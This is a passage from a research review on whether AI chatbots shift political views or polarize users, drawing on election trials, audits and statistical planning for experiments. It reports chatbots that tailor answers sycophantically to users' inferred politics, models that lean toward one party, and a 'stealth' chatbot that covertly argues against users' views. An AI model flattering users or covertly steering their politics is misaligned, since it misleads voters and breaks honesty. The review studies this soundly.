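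The gain in knowledge did not last. When participants took a similar quiz a week later without their source, the two groups scored the same. This suggests that the chatbot helped people find answers but not remember them. Few people in either group went back to their source between the surveys, although they could. The researchers sent a reminder with a link, but only about one in seven opened it.

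The chatbot had no statistically significant effect on whether people said they had voted or on whether they voted yes. But the test of voting was weak, since only 913 people answered the survey after the election. If all of them voted on their assigned measure and split about evenly, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 9 percentage points or more between the groups. Participants asked roughly nine questions and received answers averaging 96 words, which is more text than in the typical persuasive conversation that Chen and colleagues studied. But the design gave little reason to expect a difference, because the chatbot's answers came from a guide that presents both sides, and the comparison group read the same guide.

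A trial in Benin should reveal more about what access to a chatbot adds, because its control group gets no new source. Eke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, planned to recruit 3,000 university students around the presidential election of 12 April 2026. They would encourage 1,000 to use a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, encourage another 1,000 to use the same chatbot and a fact-checking one, and give the remaining 1,000 no encouragement. The researchers cover the cost and offer rewards through quizzes, but students can use the chatbots as much or as little as they like. This is an encouragement design, in which researchers randomize an incentive to use a product rather than the use itself.

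Eke and colleagues planned to collect usage logs and to measure students' policy positions, issue priorities, views of the candidates, turnout and vote choice. The logs could show how often students raised politics, which would help to tell whether a small effect means that the chatbot had little influence or that students rarely discussed politics with it. The trial is due to run until June 2027, and the registration gives no results.

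This experiment's timing limits what it can show about the election, because the encouragement was to begin on 2 April, only ten days before the vote. With 1,000 people in each group, and without adjusting for earlier answers, it could reliably detect an average effect of about 0.13 SD or larger, so it would probably miss one as small as in the stealth experiment. Some students in the control group may use chatbots too, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The results may not carry over to richer countries. Only 32% of people in Benin have internet access, and mobile data is expensive, so a free chatbot could replace much less there than it would for someone who already has a search engine and several news apps.

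## Do chatbots push users in one direction or drive them apart?

Some models favor one party when researchers force them to choose, which could push users in one direction. Many also shift their answers towards the user's own politics, which could drive users apart. But slanted answers don't necessarily change people's minds. In several experiments that measured people's choices or feelings, talking to a chatbot brought opposing sides closer, though the effect on feelings mostly faded within weeks.

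### Telling the patterns apart

A chatbot could change users' views in three ways. In a common push, everyone moves in the same direction. In divergence, each side moves away from the center, and in moderation, each side moves toward it. Suppose two equally large groups of users average 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, where higher means more conservative, and a chatbot moves everyone by 3 points.

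| | Left group | Right group | Overall average | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Common push | 33 | 73 | 53 | 40 |
| Divergence | 27 | 73 | 50 | 46 |
| Moderation | 33 | 67 | 50 | 34 |

The overall average effect measures only the shift that users have in common. To test whether chatbots drive groups apart or moderate their views, researchers need to know which group each person was in beforehand, so they can estimate the effect in each group separately and subtract one from the other.

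Both patterns can occur together. If the left group stays at 30 and the right group moves from 70 to 76, the average rises by 3 points and the distance between the groups grows by 6. This is the same as both groups shifting up 3 points and each also moving 3 points away from the average. Switching on X's algorithm may have had an effect like this, since Democrats' views barely changed.

Divergence can be as easy to detect as a common push. With 2,000 people split evenly between two groups and between chatbot and control, and a standard deviation of 25 points within each group, the standard error is about 1.1 points for the overall average and 2.2 for the distance between the groups. If the groups move equally far in opposite directions, the distance changes by twice as much as either group's average, so the test has the same chance of detecting this as it would a common push of the same size.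 Divergence is harder to detect when it is small and accompanies a strong common push. If the groups move 2 and 4 points in the same direction, the distance grows by only 2, less than one standard error.

Regression to the mean can look like moderation. Some people who rate themselves 95 one week do so partly by chance, so the group's average will be a little lower the next week even if nothing has happened to them. A control group shows how much of the change is due to this effect.

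The direction in which a chatbot argues also matters. The stealth chatbot that Kalla tested with Velez and Nikolovski argued against each participant's earlier view, so its small effect was to moderate those views.

### Which way models lean

A chatbot seems most likely to push users in one direction if it favors the same side whoever is asking. Convovo, a research and design studio, found evidence of this when it asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and forbade them to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Both rates were lower in districts that favored the other party. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts (85%), and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones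 (65%).

OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection is partly fair, because ChatGPT rarely picks a candidate in ordinary use. When Princeton University researchers asked it voting questions through real users' accounts, it recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. The forced choices reveal a tendency in the models, but few voters would see it expressed as a choice of candidate.

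Chatbots also differ in how they answer policy questions that don't force a choice. In a Washington Post test covered in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time, while Google's Gemini presented arguments from both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Neither test measured anyone's opinions, and in an earlier experiment, a model that discussed an issue in its usual way had no detectable effect on people's opinions.

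Chatbots with opposite leanings could also drive the public apart. If people at 30 on the scale mostly used a chatbot that pushed left, and people at 70 mostly used one that pushed right, each chatbot would push its own users in one direction, but the distance between the two groups would grow, which a study of a single chatbot would miss.

Chatbots could push users in the same direction without favoring a party. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots supported existing policies about 70% of the time, but supported the same trade-offs only about 34% of the time when the policy was presented as new. Some existing policies are liberal and others conservative, so a push toward all of them could cancel out on a left-right index.

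### Answers that adapt to the user

The political leaning that researchers measure in a model depends partly on who the model infers is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions that Pew had put to the US public. On the 500 questions that most divided the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the question began by identifying the asker as a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% when it identified the asker as a progressive Democrat.

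The rightward shift is larger partly because the answers had less room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel also suspect that models answer questionnaires as if the user leans left. When asked to describe the likely sender, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their responses. When asked which answer the sender wanted, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own behavior can be unreliable, but the shift in the answers themselves is large. That shift suggests that the same chatbot could push users in one direction if they don't reveal their politics, and in opposite directions if they do.

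Sycophancy is the usual name for this tendency to agree with or flatter the user. It can also appear when users never state their politics. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to simulate people with various political outlooks talking to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the simulated user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations, though a small shift counted as much as full agreement. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest when the simulated users had extreme outlooks.

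### The Princeton audit

ChatGPT can remember a real user's earlier conversations, which simulated users don't have. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) is the Princeton study that used real accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT about candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote.

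The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repetition matters because ChatGPT words its answers differently each time. If memory had no effect, an answer with memory and one without should differ about as much as two answers with the same setting. The answers with different settings differed by 0.12 SD more. Two language models rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans) without knowing which answers used memory. Each model rated all four answers to a question, so any fixed leaning it has should largely cancel out.

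With memory on, answers leaned 0.10 SD further towards the user's own party. On the judges' seven-point scale, 0.12 SD is roughly 0.1 points. If both parties' answers shifted equally, memory therefore widened the gap between what Democrats and Republicans read by less than 0.2 points. Some individual differences were much larger. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory, but with memory got one that recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

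The slant seems to come mostly from what the answers emphasize. According to a summary by Tameez (2026), answers with and without memory had a similar tone and mostly similar sources, although those with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

These results are preliminary, and the project warns that the numbers may change. The audit probably understates how far ChatGPT adapts to its users. Even with memory off, a chatbot often has access to a user's name and approximate location. The researchers also wrote the questions, so participants could not reveal their views through their own wording.

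Still, the audit comes closer to everyday use than most others. The LLM Election Observatory at MIT, which Abazorius (2026) describes in *Q&A*, repeated a fixed set of questions every few days before the midterms and tracked how the answers varied with the user's party and location. Repeating the questions can reveal changes after a company updates its model, which a four-day audit can't do. But the Princeton researchers cite the observatory as an example of an audit that doesn't consider how people use chatbots.

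All these audits measure what chatbots write. None of them asked whether the answers changed what users thought.

### Political comments after ChatGPT's release

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for divergence in what people write by analyzing 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. They then compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier.

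By this measure, liberal authors became 0.003 more liberal and conservative authors about 0.003 more conservative. That is enough to move a typical liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments that a detector attributed to ChatGPT were more likely than human ones to echo the post they replied to, which fits the sycophancy explanation. Comments also became less toxic, by about the difference between the median comment and one at the 25th percentile.

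The published coefficients suggest a different explanation for the estimated divergence, which is that both groups had moved about 0.003 towards the center a year earlier, in the comparison period. Neither group appears to have moved outward when ChatGPT came out. Liberals' average slant changed by only 0.0001, and conservatives moved 0.0003 towards the center.

That earlier movement looks like regression to the mean. Wang and colleagues labeled authors liberal or conservative using comments from June to November 2021, which include the "before" months of the comparison year. Someone who happened to use many liberal phrases that fall was more likely to be labeled liberal, and would probably return to their usual language in the winter. By fall 2022 that return had already happened. The researchers also tested made-up earlier launch dates and found no sign of polarization, but those tests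 might miss this problem. Regression to the mean could account for most of the effect, so the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT drove people apart.

The fall in toxicity does not depend on these labels. But there were midterm elections on 8 November 2022 and none in 2021, so the fall may reflect tempers cooling after the vote. If someone used ChatGPT to draft a comment, the comment's slant and politeness show what they were willing to post, which may differ from what they believe.

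### Does agreement make people more extreme?

A chatbot can lean towards a user's side and still moderate that user's view. Suppose a user at 30 on the scale receives an answer at 40. The answer is left of center but closer to the center than the user is, so the user may move toward the center after reading it.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how sycophantic advice affects people's choices. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision either immediately, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann defined polarization as the gap between the average choices of people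 who had leaned in opposite directions.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD compared with no conversation. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. The extra-sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one did, and its effect compared with no conversation was not statistically significant.

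The likely reason is that people learned something. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot raised accuracy by 0.12 SD, so even a flattering reply probably contained facts or counterarguments the person had missed. The same may not happen in partisan disputes, where people have often already heard the main arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an earlier experiment on four highly polarized political issues that found no effect from standard models, although openly sycophantic or disagreeable ones sometimes shifted attitudes. Their own result is good evidence that sycophancy does not automatically polarize people, but weaker evidence that chatbots reduce political polarization.

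### The Financial Times simulation

In a March 2026 Financial Times column, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch reported that all the leading chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions. Grok steered conversations towards the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the center-left. The nudge away from extremes remained even when a chatbot knew the user's politics. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the users' positions came from the Cooperative Election Study, a US academic survey.

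But the conversations did not involve real users. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that language models played the users, and that Burn-Murdoch calculated each one's final opinion as 80% of their starting position plus 20% of the chatbot's answer. This rule makes moderation very likely. If the chatbot's answer belongs at 45 for everyone, the group at 30 ends up at

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 45 = 33,

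and the group at 70 ends up at 65. The distance falls from 40 to 32. It could grow only if the chatbot's answers to the two groups were further apart than the groups themselves.

Rosen-Birch fairly objects that the research cited for the 20% weight tested chatbots that had been instructed to persuade. The simulation does suggest that chatbots' answers are less extreme than the views of committed partisans, but how far real people would move towards those answers was an assumption in the simulation.

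### Conversations that warm feelings between parties

Experiments with real people offer better evidence of moderation, although they mostly concern feelings about the parties. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), people talked to a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. In one of the paper's five studies, which had no control group, 500 Democrats and Republicans rated the other party 4.3 points higher on the 100-point feeling thermometer after a ten-minute conversation.

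A controlled study of 679 Democrats found a bigger difference. Those who discussed environmental policy with a "Republican" chatbot later rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, compared with 17.0 among those who debated cats and dogs with a chatbot and 17.1 among those who played a video game, a gap of about 0.58 SD. Conversations that corrected more of a person's mistaken beliefs about Republicans also tended to produce more warmth toward them. Democrats had greatly underestimated Republicans' support for green products. The chatbot's positions were more extreme than those of real Republicans, but still closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses.

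In a further study of 1,104 Democrats, the initial effect on warmth of 0.46 SD had shrunk to 0.05 SD a week later and was no longer statistically significant. Pooling the two controlled studies gave a one-week effect of 0.12 SD.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues varied both the party a chatbot claimed to support and whether it agreed with the participant on an issue. The 1,983 participants exchanged up to four rounds of messages with the chatbot. The comparison group talked to one that claimed to share their party and agreed with them. Affective polarization was 5.3 points lower than in this group among participants whose chatbot claimed to support the opposing party but agreed with them, and 3.1 points lower among those whose chatbot claimed to share their party but disagreed. Participants' positions on the issue did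 not change detectably. At least four weeks later, neither difference in affective polarization was still significant.

Talking to an opponent who agreed with them mainly made people warmer towards the other party, by 4.3 points. Talking to an ally who disagreed mainly made them cooler towards their own party, by 2.3 points, and few people would call that change reconciliation. The study had no group that skipped the conversation. Talking to an ally who agreed may have increased polarization, which would make the other conversations look more helpful than they were.

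The format of a conversation also matters. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 people to argue for or against their own view on an issue, either with a chatbot that took the opposite side or in an essay. Arguing for their own view with the chatbot reduced affective polarization more than arguing against it. Overall, the chatbot did no better than the essay, but only 58 people wrote essays, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the chatbot.

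For comparison, pushing hostile posts down the feed on X for a week raised warmth towards the other party by about 2 points. Some of the chatbot effects are larger, but participants answered right after a conversation designed to produce a particular reaction. Deployed chatbots also don't normally introduce themselves as Republicans or Democrats. The chatbot experiments show that a chatbot can briefly warm feelings between the parties, but not whether ordinary use does.

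### What a polarization study has to record

In a persuasion study, researchers choose the position that the chatbot argues for. If they assign participants at random, they can measure its effect by comparing final ratings, without knowing what anyone thought beforehand.

A polarization study needs each person's party and earlier opinions, because these determine which shifts move that person further from the other side. Researchers should collect the answers that sort people into sides separately from the "before" measurement, to avoid the problem in the Reddit study. They should also recruit from both parties. The controlled studies of warmth by Lira Luttges and colleagues recruited only Democrats, so they can't show whether the parties' feelings converged. Participants should rate each party separately, so that researchers can tell warmth towards opponents from disappointment with allies.

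Two people in the same treatment group may receive chatbot answers that lean in opposite directions, so researchers need to record the answers, the model version, whether memory was on and what information about the user the chatbot could access. They should compare each answer with the user's own position as well as with the political center, since a left-leaning answer could moderate one user's views and make another's more extreme.

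Finally, researchers need to know which chatbots Democrats and Republicans use outside the experiment, because assigning everyone the same one removes any divergence that comes from the two groups choosing different chatbots.

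## What can the effect sizes and null results from feeds tell us about chatbots?

Researchers can use the feed experiments to plan chatbot studies, but not to predict what those studies will find. The experiments show how precisely surveys measure political attitudes, how many participants drop out and how many ignore their assignment. Their null results rule out moderate effects of particular changes to a feed, but mostly don't rule out small ones. If few of a chatbot's users ask about any given issue, its average effect on views about that issue is also likely to be small. Researchers would need thousands of people in each group to distinguish such an effect from zero.

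### Finding no effect and ruling one out

The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a podcast from a US think tank, summarizes one of Meta's experiments as showing that less exposure to like-minded content "does not change political attitudes." The paper's claim is narrower. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effects and could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each of their eight outcomes. A true effect of 0.05 SD would contradict the podcast but not the paper. Tadepalli makes a similar inference about chatbots, answering "no" to whether persuasion in studies carries over to the real world, mainly because nobody has seen it there.

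An equivalence test distinguishes evidence that an effect is negligible from an inconclusive null result. Researchers first set bounds on the effects they would consider too small to matter, such as −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. They then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect fits entirely inside those bounds. They need to choose the bounds before seeing the data, because wide enough bounds would make any null result look conclusive.

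Switching off X's algorithm changed the index of policy and news attitudes by 0.017 SD. The p-value that Gauthier and colleagues published implies a 90% interval from about −0.020 to 0.054 SD, so the result passes an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.1 SD but narrowly fails one with bounds of ±0.05 SD. Meta's political advertising experiment passes the stricter test, since its 95% interval excludes effects above 0.043 SD. The like-minded-source experiment fails the stricter test, at least for Facebook users as a whole.

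Whether 0.05 SD is small depends on the comparison. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the US has grown by 0.021 SD a year. A feed that caused all of this growth would add only about 0.005 SD in three months, roughly a quarter of the smallest effect that the like-minded-source experiment could reliably detect, even among its own participants. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* raises the same objection. It puts the effect of Meta's feed changes below 0.03 SD, against national growth of 1.1 SD, and concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media contributed substantially to polarization. But it also gives other reasons to doubt that social media did.

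Researchers can also interpret a null result with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment in which people in France deactivated Facebook. The Bayes factors for its polarization outcomes ranged from 0.06 to 0.14, so the data were about 7 to 17 times as likely if deactivation had no effect as under the alternative hypothesis. This is more informative than "not significant", but it depends on how large an effect the alternative assumed. If the alternative assumed a large effect, the Bayes factor can favor no effect even when there is a small one.

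*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) observes that when experiments and observational studies disagree, researchers often assume that the experiments are right because they are less biased. Randomization removes an important bias, but it can't make a three-month experiment informative about the effects of ten years of use.

### How small an effect can a study detect?

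Researchers use the minimum detectable effect before a study to decide how many people to recruit. With n people in each of two groups, it is about

2.8 × √(2(1 − R²)/n) SD.

R² is the share of the variation in final answers that people's earlier answers explain. The square root is the standard error of the difference between the groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant, but if the true effect were exactly that large, half of all studies would miss significance by chance. A true effect 0.84 standard errors larger raises the chance of a significant result to 80%.

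With 1,000 people per group and no earlier answers to adjust for, the minimum detectable effect is 0.125 SD. If earlier answers explain 60% of the variation in later ones, adjusting for them lowers it to 0.079 SD, as much as recruiting two and a half times as many people would.

The X experiment shows how much a baseline measurement can improve precision. Gauthier and colleagues asked about partisanship and feelings towards the parties both before and after people changed feeds, but asked about policy priorities and current events only afterwards. The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on have standard errors of about 0.018 SD for the first set of outcomes and 0.043 SD for the second. Given the group sizes, this implies that the regressions explain roughly 90% of the variance in the first set and a little under half in the second. The null result for partisanship and affective polarization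 is therefore fairly precise, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.03 SD, although it comes from at most 1,206 people.

Meta's experiments were much larger. The chronological-feed study had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). With two equal groups on Facebook and an R² of 0.7, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.02 SD. That R² is realistic for affective polarization, because the like-minded-source experiment's published minimum detectable effect of 0.019 SD implies a similar value if its groups were also equal.

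A study will miss a true effect exactly as large as its minimum detectable effect one time in five, so the minimum detectable effect is not a limit on what the true effect could be. The confidence interval shows which effects the data exclude, and it depends on the estimate as well as the sample size.

The eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a minimum detectable effect of about 0.08 SD, assuming equal group sizes across the three groups, no dropout and an R² of 0.6. If the stealth chatbot's true effect is the estimated 0.034 SD, a study of this size would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding it statistically significant.

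### Feed and chatbot estimates side by side

The table lists the main estimates. Except in the row on warmth, positive numbers mean a shift towards the position the chatbot or ad argued for, towards conservative positions on X, or towards more polarization. The sign ≈ marks an interval calculated from a published p-value or from the sample size, and a dash marks a figure that can't be calculated without further assumptions. For yes-or-no outcomes, the minimum effect in SDs is calculated from the largest SD such an outcome can have, which is 50 percentage points.

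| Treatment | Length | Outcome | Effect in SD | Original units | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological Facebook feed (Guess and colleagues) | 3 months | Affective polarization | Under 0.03 | – | – |
| Fewer like-minded sources (Nyhan and colleagues) | 3 months | Seven of eight attitude outcomes | Within 0.03 of zero | – | Within about ±0.1 SD |
| No political ads (Allcott and colleagues) | 6 weeks | Affective and issue polarization, among others | Near zero | – | Excludes effects above 0.043 SD |
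| X algorithm on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | Policy and news attitudes | 0.124 | 5.5 percentage points on the Trump investigations | 0.04 to 0.21 SD |
| X algorithm off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | Policy and news attitudes | 0.017 | −1.0 percentage point on the Trump investigations | ≈ −0.03 to 0.06 SD |
| Hostile posts moved down on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 7 days | Warmth towards the other party | – | 2.1 points out of 100 | 0.15 to 4.06 points |
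| Five altered feeds, averaged (Stray and colleagues) | 6 months | Affective polarization | −0.027 | Gap between party ratings 1.5 points smaller | – |
| Stealth chatbot (Kalla and colleagues) | 8 weeks | One economic policy | 0.034 | 1 percentage point | ≈ −0.05 to 0.12 SD |
| Overt chatbot (Kalla and colleagues) | One conversation | The same policy | 0.36 | 21 percentage points | ≈ 0.27 to 0.45 SD |
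| Newer chatbots (Chen and colleagues) | One conversation | College tuition for immigrants | At least 0.41 | 20.3 percentage points | 18.5 to 22.1 points |
| Campaign ad (Chen and colleagues) | 30 to 60 seconds | College tuition for immigrants | At least 0.27 | 13.5 percentage points | 11.0 to 16.0 points |

The estimates in the SD column are less comparable than they look. The 0.36 SD estimate is an average over people who had a persuasive conversation, while the 0.034 SD estimate includes people who may never have mentioned the policy. Researchers also measured most of the feed effects while the feed was still altered, but measured the overt effects right after a conversation, before they could fade.

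Effects of the same size in standard deviations (SD) may not be equally important. In an evenly split yes-or-no vote, one SD is 50 percentage points, so a shift of 0.02 SD changes one vote in a hundred and could decide a close election. On a feeling thermometer with an SD of 25 points, the same shift is half a point, about as much as Americans' ratings of the other party fall in an average year.

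An intervention that changes one outcome also may not change another that matters more. Argyle and colleagues found that AI messages changed attitudes on an issue and shifted support towards candidates who agreed with the message. The messages had weaker and less consistent effects on democratic reciprocity, a measure of how people treat their political opponents. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures.

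Significant estimates from small studies tend to be too large, because only large estimates reach significance when the standard error is large. Suppose switching on X's algorithm really shifts attitudes by 0.06 SD, and the standard error is 0.043 SD. Only estimates above about 0.084 SD would be significant. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 29% of their estimates would pass that threshold, and those estimates would average 0.11 SD, nearly twice the true effect.

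The published estimate of 0.124 SD is therefore quite compatible with a true effect half as large. Anyone repeating the experiment would be wise to design it to detect an effect of 0.06 SD, which takes about four times as many people. This bias is much weaker in large studies. The 20-point effect that Chen and colleagues found with newer chatbots is more than 20 standard errors from zero, so this kind of selection can hardly have inflated it.

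### From one conversation to an average effect

A simple model connects the effect of a conversation to the effect of having a chatbot available:

average effect ≈ share of users who have a relevant conversation × effect among those users.

The two factors correspond to receiving a message and accepting it, the steps that Chen and colleagues take from Zaller's account of persuasion. The share of users who have a relevant conversation is the share who receive the message, and the effect among those users reflects how far they accept it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) observe in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under enforced exposure. In terms of the model, such research sets the share close to 100% and estimates only the second factor.

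Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users have a persuasive conversation about some policy, and that it moves them by 0.36 SD, as in the overt condition of the eight-week experiment. The average effect on all users is 0.10 × 0.36 = 0.036 SD. Turning the formula for the minimum detectable effect around gives the number of people needed in each group. If R² is 0.6, this is

2 × (1 − 0.6) × (2.8 / 0.036)² ≈ 4,800.

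The eight-week experiment had at most about a quarter of that number per group. Without earlier answers, the requirement would be about 12,100.

The average in this example is almost the same as the stealth estimate of 0.034 SD, though weaker arguments that reached more people could also have produced that estimate.

Halving the share quadruples the required sample size. The next table keeps the immediate effect at 0.36 SD and R² at 0.6. The last column shows the case where everyone had their conversation a month before the final survey and 40% of the effect remains, roughly as in the UK follow-ups.

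| Share with a relevant conversation | Average effect, measured at once | People per group | People per group if 40% of the effect remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 SD | 190 | 1,200 |
| 25% | 0.09 SD | 770 | 4,800 |
| 10% | 0.036 SD | 4,800 | 30,000 |
| 5% | 0.018 SD | 19,400 | 121,000 |
| 1% | 0.0036 SD | 484,000 | 3 million |

In everyday use, conversations would be spread over the study, so the effect would fade less than in the last column. If each of these users has one conversation on a random day during eight weeks, and 40% of the effect survives each month, an average of about 46% remains at the end. With a share of 10%, the average effect would be about 0.017 SD, and the study would need around 23,000 people per group. The effect could be larger if users had repeated conversations, and would be smaller if their only conversation came in the first week.

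Researchers know more about the second factor than the first. The model requires the share of people who raise a topic at least once. Zu's counts of conversations don't measure that share, which grows with the length of the study.

The second factor changes as AI models improve, and survey participants may be unusually willing listeners. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that participants from a survey site were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through an advertisement on Meta's platforms. Using a survey effect in the model could therefore make the average too high.

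The model also assumes that a chatbot has no effect on people who never raise the topic with it. But a user might, for example, repeat an argument to a friend, so the average effect on the public could be larger than the model implies.

### What advertising and campaign contact suggest

The same problem arose earlier with political ads, which persuade people in surveys but seem to do much less in real campaigns. Chen and colleagues' experts gave a median estimate that 14% of an ad's survey effect would remain if it ran on YouTube, but individual estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

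The experts' answers vary too widely to support a confident forecast. The video that Chen and colleagues tested still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks. Applied to that effect, the experts' answers imply that a real campaign would move viewers by 0.05 points at the lowest estimate, 0.7 at the median and 3 at the highest. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, partly because experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They also cite a 2018 review by Kalla and Broockman of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact in US general elections had minimal persuasive effects.

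The eight-week chatbot experiment gives a rough equivalent of this ratio. The stealth effect was about 9% of the overt effect in SDs, and about 5% on the yes-or-no policy question. Both figures are within the experts' range, though they measure something different, because the stealth chatbot argued less openly and had to wait for the topic to come up. Still, a rough estimate of the effect in everyday use could be 5% to 14% of the effect in a survey, with a wide margin on either side.

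Applying that discount to the 0.36 SD effect of an open conversation gives an average effect of 0.02 to 0.05 SD. Meta's advertising experiment, which measured different outcomes, ruled out effects above 0.043 SD. So a deployed chatbot's average effect could easily be as small as the effects that experiment couldn't rule out, even if a conversation with the chatbot is far more persuasive than an ad.

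A method's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their paid chatbot advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 net votes, assuming a lasting effect of 5 points on people who talk to the chatbot. That is an average of about 0.04 points across everyone who sees the advertisement. They considered this estimate a possible upper limit because people respond more readily to a university's advertisements than to others.

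A month of YouTube ads would reach an estimated 42 million people and win 21,000 votes if 1% of the survey effect remained. If 14% remained, which was the experts' median estimate, the ads would win about 294,000 votes. Deployed chatbots don't have to recruit an audience because people already use them.

Comparisons with ads from other studies deserve more caution. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes the shift of nearly 4 points in the US election experiment as considerably larger than strategists usually see from video ads. But the election researchers took the ad effects from earlier experiments, and Chen and colleagues point out that those experiments had different participants and settings. Chen and colleagues' own comparison on immigration is more reliable because it tested an ad and chatbots on the same pool of people. The chatbots' effect was about one and a half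 times the ad's.

### Which feed numbers carry over?

The most useful numbers from the feed experiments are about measurement. Researchers who ask the same questions before and after can reasonably plan for an R² of about 0.7 for affective polarization. For opinions on a single policy, 0.6 is a more cautious guess, but researchers should check it in a pilot because the feed studies offer little direct evidence on such questions.

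Chatbot studies can also use these dropout and compliance rates as starting points, at least if they recruit in a similar way. In the X experiment, about 22% of participants left, and about 85% of the rest reported sticking to their assigned feed. If a chatbot study had the same rates, and the treatment did nothing for people who ignored their assignment, noncompliance would raise the sample needed in the example with a share of 10% from the 4,800 people per group calculated above to 4,800 / 0.85² ≈ 6,700. Dropouts would raise it further, to about 8,600. A study that changes a chatbot people already use might lose fewer participants than one that asks them to switch.

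A chatbot study that plans to weight volunteers' answers to represent all users should also expect to lose precision, as Meta's like-minded-source experiment did.

Feed effects can help researchers decide how small an effect is worth detecting. A study of party feelings could defensibly aim to detect an effect of about 0.02 SD, which is one year of the national trend in affective polarization. If baseline measures explained 70% of the variance in the outcome (an R² of 0.7), the study would need about 11,800 people per group. The 0.02 SD target is based on which effects would matter, so it doesn't depend on chatbots behaving like feeds.

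None of the feed estimates can serve as a forecast for chatbots. Meta's null results come mostly from changing the feeds of people who had used the platforms for years, so at best they suggest what might happen if a company changed one feature for longtime chatbot users. The effect of switching on X's algorithm depended on what X promoted in 2023, and the estimate comes from people who had chosen to avoid the algorithm. The effect of moving hostile posts has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot that is polite about both parties.

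The stealth experiment is a better starting point because it measured a chatbot's effect over weeks of use, although its interval is wide. Averaging its estimate with the null results from Facebook would narrow the interval, but the added precision would come from experiments on feeds rather than chatbots. To find out whether the effect on a single policy is as large as 0.02 SD, researchers would need about 15,700 chatbot users in each group, assuming an R² of 0.6 and no dropouts.

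## Which feed experiment designs can be reused for chatbots?

Experiments in which researchers change a feed's content through their own software carry over best to chatbots. Researchers can build a chatbot that differs from the ordinary version in a single behavior and records every conversation. They could also pay people to stop using a chatbot or encourage them to start, but the political effects are probably so small that these studies would need very large samples. Switching off a feed's ranking has no direct counterpart, because a chatbot has no chronological version. If researchers assign individuals to conditions, none of these designs can measure how politics changes once most of a country uses chatbots.

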